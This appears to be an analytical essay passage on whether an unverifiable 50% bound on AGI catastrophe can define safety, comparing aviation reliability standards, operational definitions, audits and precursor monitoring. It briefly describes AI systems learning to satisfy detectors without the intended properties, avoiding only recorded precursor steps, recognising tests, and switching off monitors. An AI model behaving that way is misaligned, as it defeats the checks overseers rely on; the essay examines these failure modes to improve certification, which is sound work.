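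If the developer never deploys, the probability of catastrophe is $R$. Suppose $R$ is 60% and the probability $D$ that deployment itself causes a catastrophe is 40%. If the pivotal task is certain to work, deployment lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 60% to 40%. If the task has an even chance of working, deployment lowers it only to 58%. If the chance is below about 44%, deployment raises it. A developer who cites the danger from rivals to justify deployment therefore needs evidence that the task will work, in addition to evidence about the system's safety.

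The comparison also changes if the developer can wait for a limited time. Suppose a year of further work would reduce $D$ from 40% to 20%, and the task, once done, would certainly stop the rivals. If there is a 5% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe during that year, waiting lowers the total risk from 40% to 24%. If that chance is 30%, waiting raises the total risk to 44%. Waiting and deploying now are equally risky when the chance is 25%, so the danger from rivals over the next year matters more to this decision than the danger over the next few decades.

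Estimates of that danger are as hard to verify as the bound, and developers have a reason to exaggerate them. If five companies each believe their own system carries a 40% risk and their rivals' systems a 60% risk, each can argue for deploying first, although they cannot all be right about whose system is safer.

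## Whether an unverifiable bound can define a safely aligned AGI

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Nate Soares defines a "safe" AGI as one whose deployment has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Nobody has a reliable way to show this before a first deployment, so developers could build an AGI that is safe in Soares's sense and never know it. Whether that makes the definition a bad one depends on what people need it for.

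### Meaning and measurement

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that scientists should define a concept by the operations they use to measure it, and he called the concept "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". To know what "length" means is to know how to measure an object's length, for example by laying a rod along it end over end. Today, an operational definition is one that states which observation or procedure decides whether a term applies. Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, such as flowing evenly whatever else happens. Bridgman objected that we have no assurance that anything in nature has those properties.

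Bridgman's own work gave him a practical reason to care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could say how high it was. He held that physical concepts are undefined in regions that experiment has not reached, and that any statement about such a region is an extrapolation that only later experiments can justify. By this standard, a claim about the risk from the first AGI has no definite meaning before deployment, and only the deployment itself could justify it.

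Few philosophers now accept so strict a standard. The usual objection is that a term can mean more than any one test for it. If "temperature" meant only the reading on a particular thermometer, that thermometer could never be wrong. Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, argued more generally that when a measuring method defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid. If "safe" meant only "passed these tests", nobody could ask whether an unsafe AGI might pass them, which is the first question a reviewer should ask.

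Scientists also rely on concepts that they cannot measure directly. Bridgman himself accepted the idea of stress inside a solid body, which engineers calculate from forces they can measure and a theory of how materials behave. He was content as long as the theory connected to measurement at some point. The probability of an AGI catastrophe also connects to measurement, through test results and incident records, but there is no well-tested theory that leads from those measurements to the behaviour of an AGI. The bound therefore has a meaning, though its connection to observation is far looser than that of stress in a beam.

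### Four jobs for a definition

A definition can fix a target, supply a test, settle disputes and guide research, but few definitions do all of these well. A legal blood-alcohol limit gives the police a test and settles most arguments in court. It is less good at stating the target, which is to stop impaired people from driving, because some drivers are impaired below the limit. The 50% bound is roughly the opposite, since it states the target well but is a poor way to test a system or settle disputes.

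An unverifiable bound can define the target well if the claim also specifies the system, the exposure and an end date. People can agree more easily on what counts as a death than on what counts as "good values". In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini listed several ways to state a reliability requirement, and recommended the probability of surviving a whole mission for systems with a natural mission time. That measure suits a pivotal task, which has a natural mission time.

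But the target is safety, which is not the same as alignment. A system with goals its builders didn't intend might never get the means to kill anyone, and one with exactly the goals they intended could still cause a catastrophe by accident. Yudkowsky treats the two as the same when he writes, in MIRI's version of his list, that if there are any survivors, "you solved alignment". Soares distinguishes them, treating safety as a proxy for the real goal, a future that goes well in the long run. He suggests dropping the word "safety" if it leads researchers to build something harmless and useless that they can argue counts as an AGI.

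The bound is useful for rejecting research ideas. Yudkowsky asks how each proposal would help to align a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs, and he reports that many clever-sounding proposals fail this test. The bound is much less useful for improving the ideas that pass, because a researcher who lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 60% may see no sign of the improvement, whereas an engineer working on a battery can measure its capacity every week.

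The definition is least useful for testing systems and settling disputes. It gives no procedure for checking whether a particular system meets the bound, and even waiting to see what happens would not provide an answer.

### What the outcome would show

A deployment with a 5% risk ends without a catastrophe 95% of the time, and one with a 50% risk does so half the time. Survival is therefore only 1.9 times as likely at a 5% risk as at a 50% risk. An assessor who began with even odds between the two figures and then saw no catastrophe would assign a probability of about 66% to the risk having been 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other alternatives to the 5% estimate.

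| Rival estimate of the risk | How strongly survival favours 5% | Probability of 5% after survival, from even odds | How strongly a catastrophe favours the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 times | 51% | 2 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 66% | 10 times |
| 90% | 9.5 times | 90% | 18 times |
| 99% | 95 times | 99% | 19.8 times |

Yudkowsky expects near-certain death from present methods, so one successful deployment of a system built with them would be strong evidence against his forecast for that system, but very little evidence about whether it had met his bound. If deployments were independent and equally risky, five successes in a row would favour a 5% risk of catastrophe over a 50% risk by a factor of about 25. But a successful pivotal task is supposed to make further deployments of this kind unnecessary.

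A catastrophe would be more informative than a success, but it would not prove that the risk exceeded the bound, because a system with a true risk of 5% can still cause one. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to draw a conclusion from it. The same bias makes the Earth's survival weak evidence about the risk of collider disasters.

Taken literally, his remark about survivors makes the outcome the test of safety, which is a mistake. Surviving a round of Russian roulette does not make the revolver safe. The outcome also comes too late to help the person deciding whether to deploy, since under the sample claim the death count would not be final until twenty years after deployment began.

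### A requirement that nobody could check

Aviation is the best precedent for keeping a number that nobody can verify. Critical systems on civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no available method could show in advance that complex software meets this requirement, but they deny that it is meaningless. If a system failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. (This implies that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day.) Because an airliner has many critical systems, they do not think the requirement is unreasonable.

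A bound on the probability of a crash is set by deciding how many crashes people will accept and working backwards, so it shouldn't be changed because it is hard to measure. The same applies to a bound on the probability of an AGI catastrophe. If people most want to avoid a billion deaths, a definition of safety based on something easier to measure would be about a different event.

Under this bound, an aligned system need not share human values perfectly or be proven harmless, though people often take "aligned" to mean one or the other. Yudkowsky and Soares both reject those readings, which are incompatible with a bound as loose as 50%. Soares dislikes the word "safety" partly because he thinks many people who use it would never accept a risk, however large the benefit.

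An unverifiable number can still help people compare proposals. If two versions of a plan differ only in whether the system has access to a DNA synthesiser, assessors can often agree on which is riskier without agreeing on how risky either one is. They can also vary the number, including the worst case, to see whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this as a bare minimum when a computer's reliability is unknown. Suppose the risk from a rival's AGI is 60%, and an assessor can say only that the risk from deployment is between 10% and 50%. If the pivotal task is certain to work, deploying is less risky than never deploying across that whole range. If the task has an even chance of working, deploying is less risky only when its own risk is below about 43%, so the assessor needs better evidence.

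The comparison with aviation is limited, however, because a fleet flies enough hours to expose a large error in the estimated failure rate. The fleet in the example flies about 100 million hours, too few to verify a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which would take about three billion hours without a failure. But if the true rate were $10^{-7}$, about ten failures would occur, and engineers could investigate them. A first AGI deployment offers no similar chance to discover that the estimate was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

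### Disagreement and the retreat to good practice

Without an agreed procedure, assessors can use the same words and reach almost any conclusion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the danger into a chain of premises, gave each a rough subjective probability, and estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. A month later, Yudkowsky published his list, in which he put the probability that an AGI built with current techniques kills everyone at "roughly 1".

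The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Carlsmith's figure allows for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system by 2070, and it counts humanity's permanent disempowerment as well as its extinction. But if there were a 40% chance that someone would deploy such a system by then, an overall risk of 10% would still mean a risk of only 25% given deployment. Further evidence may not bring two such assessors closer to agreement, because they may also disagree about how likely an unsafe system is to produce that evidence.

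If competent assessors give estimates from 5% to 95% for the same machine, a developer can find one whose estimate meets the bound. The definition then limits which assessor the developer can use more than which system it can deploy.

Certifiers tend to replace a number they cannot check with a list of practices. The committee behind DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, considered setting numerical limits on the probability of errors remaining after verification. It concluded that the available methods gave results nobody could trust to the level required, so it issued guidelines on good practice and documentation instead. The $10^{-9}$ requirement for aircraft systems excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the figure came from an analysis of the whole aircraft's risk, it should cover failures from every cause.

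The committee's choice has some merit. A requirement that nobody can use to accept or reject a product may do less to protect passengers than to help lawyers after an accident. Good practice also probably makes software better, but following it does not establish how reliable the software is. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, engineers who used IEC 61508, a general standard that prescribes stricter practices for more critical systems, still did not agree on what compliance showed about a finished product. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

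Some people had even cited Littlewood and Strigini's arguments in defence of DO-178B, arguing that a standard should not require a demonstration that nobody can give. Requirements still became stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's. Littlewood and Strigini warn that compliance-based schemes give companies little incentive to learn what works. Accidents supply some of that incentive for aircraft, but a list of practices for the first AGI would have to be right before any accident happened.

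### Defining safety by belief or by properties

The bound therefore works much better as a goal than as a way to certify a system, but there are several ways to add something checkable. One is based on Yudkowsky's request for "justifiable cause to believe" that the system will not kill everyone. On this definition, a deployment is safe if the available evidence justifies the belief that its risk is below 50%. Reviewers can examine that justification before anyone starts the system, by checking the premises, calculations and doubts. Littlewood and Strigini describe what engineers can show as a claim together with a level of confidence in it, so the definition would have to state how much confidence counts as justified.

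The drawback is that "safe" then depends on the available evidence as well as the machine. Two laboratories could own identical systems, and only the one with better evidence would have a safe one. A justified belief can also be wrong. If assessors correctly judged the risk of each of many deployments to be 49%, nearly half would end in catastrophe although nobody had reasoned badly. Yudkowsky's phrase is also stricter in ordinary English than his number, since a person who thinks a bridge has a 49% chance of collapsing would not normally claim good cause to believe that it will hold.

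Developers would respond by improving the file they show reviewers, which is easier than improving the system. They could choose which tests to run, stop when the results looked good, and hire people who write persuasively. Reviewers can limit this by naming in advance the evidence they want and treating its absence as a reason to refuse.

Another fix is to define safety by properties of the system, such as having no disposition to seize control or always letting its operators switch it off. These are facts about the finished system, so inspectors might be able to confirm them without running it at full power. This definition would also give researchers something more specific to work on than a probability.

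Bridgman's complaint about absolute time also applies to defining a safe AGI by a list of properties. A trained network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "a disposition" or "a goal", and researchers would have to connect those words to something they can observe. The tools they have tried so far, such as probes, do not reliably detect even whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A list of properties also leaves out the system's circumstances. Always accepting an order to stop is little protection if the system can do the damage before anyone thinks to give the order. If developers train a system until a detector reports the right properties, they may teach it to satisfy the detector without having those properties.

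### Defining safety by procedures or precursors

A regulator might prefer to define a safe AGI as one that has passed a named procedure, such as a fixed set of audits by outside teams. This would settle most disputes, since anyone can find out whether a system passed. It would also make Gillies's objection a practical problem, because under this definition a critic who shows that dangerous systems can pass has not shown that any certified system is unsafe.

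The psychologists who took up Bridgman's ideas found a better way to use such definitions. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since they had last eaten. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed a measure he could control in an experiment. Later researchers treated such definitions as provisional tools. AI regulators could likewise call a system "certified under version 3 of the procedure" and keep the word "safe" for the bound. Bridgman recommended separate names for separate operations for much the same reason.

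Even a good procedure provides weaker evidence once developers work to pass it. Suppose unsafe systems pass 5% of the time and safe ones always pass. For an assessor who starts at 50%, a single pass lowers the probability that the system is unsafe to about 5%. Now suppose the developer makes twenty versions, all safe or all unsafe, and submits them one at a time until one passes. If they are unsafe and pass independently, at least one will pass 64% of the time. An assessor who hears only about the pass should therefore lower the probability only to 39%. Requiring developers to report every attempt would help, but it would not catch a developer who had rehearsed the procedure in private.

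The last repair replaces the catastrophe with precursors that people can survive and count. A system might qualify as safe if it switches off a monitor or enters a computer without permission less than once in a million actions. About three million representative, independent actions without such an event would support that limit at 95% confidence. Assessors who disagreed could run more tests, and researchers would get the regular feedback that a bound on catastrophe does not provide.

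A limit on precursors is not securely tied to the chance of a billion deaths. In MIRI's version of his list, Yudkowsky says that for early observations to help, people would have to forecast correctly which problems will appear at the dangerous level, bring all of them about in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work later. He doubts that they can do all of this. Even if he is too pessimistic, a limit on precursors cannot substitute for a limit on catastrophe without evidence on each of these points.

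The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older attempt to extend a scale beyond the range of trusted instruments. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns in which mercury vaporised and glass melted by how much pieces of clay shrank. He later linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of silver, which overlapped with both, and calculated that one furnace reached 21,877°F. The chemist John Daniell noticed the error because silver melts soon after it glows bright red, while Wedgwood's figures put its melting point several times higher than red heat. Daniell could correct the scale because he had other experience of very hot things and could melt silver at will. Assessors who extend a scale from minor misbehaviour to a global catastrophe have no comparable way to check its upper end.

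Developers can also reduce the precursors more than they reduce the danger. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that begins with a recorded precursor, and a 10% chance of causing one that leaves no record. The developers train it until the first figure is 1%, but in about half of the cases they remove, the system has only learned to avoid the recorded step, so the second figure rises to 25%. The total risk has then fallen only from 40% to 26%. The deployment would still meet the 50% bound, but anyone who mistook the measured 1% for the total risk would wrongly believe that it also met the 5% bound.

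A rule for a real deployment could combine these approaches without treating them as equivalent. It might read: "A deployment is safe if its probability of causing more than a billion deaths is below 50%. It is certified if a panel that the developer did not choose examines the results of the named audits, the record of precursors and every failed attempt, and finds that they justify believing that it is safe. Certification lapses if anyone shows that an unsafe system could probably have produced the same results." Under this rule, a critic can argue that a certified system is unsafe without contradicting the definition.
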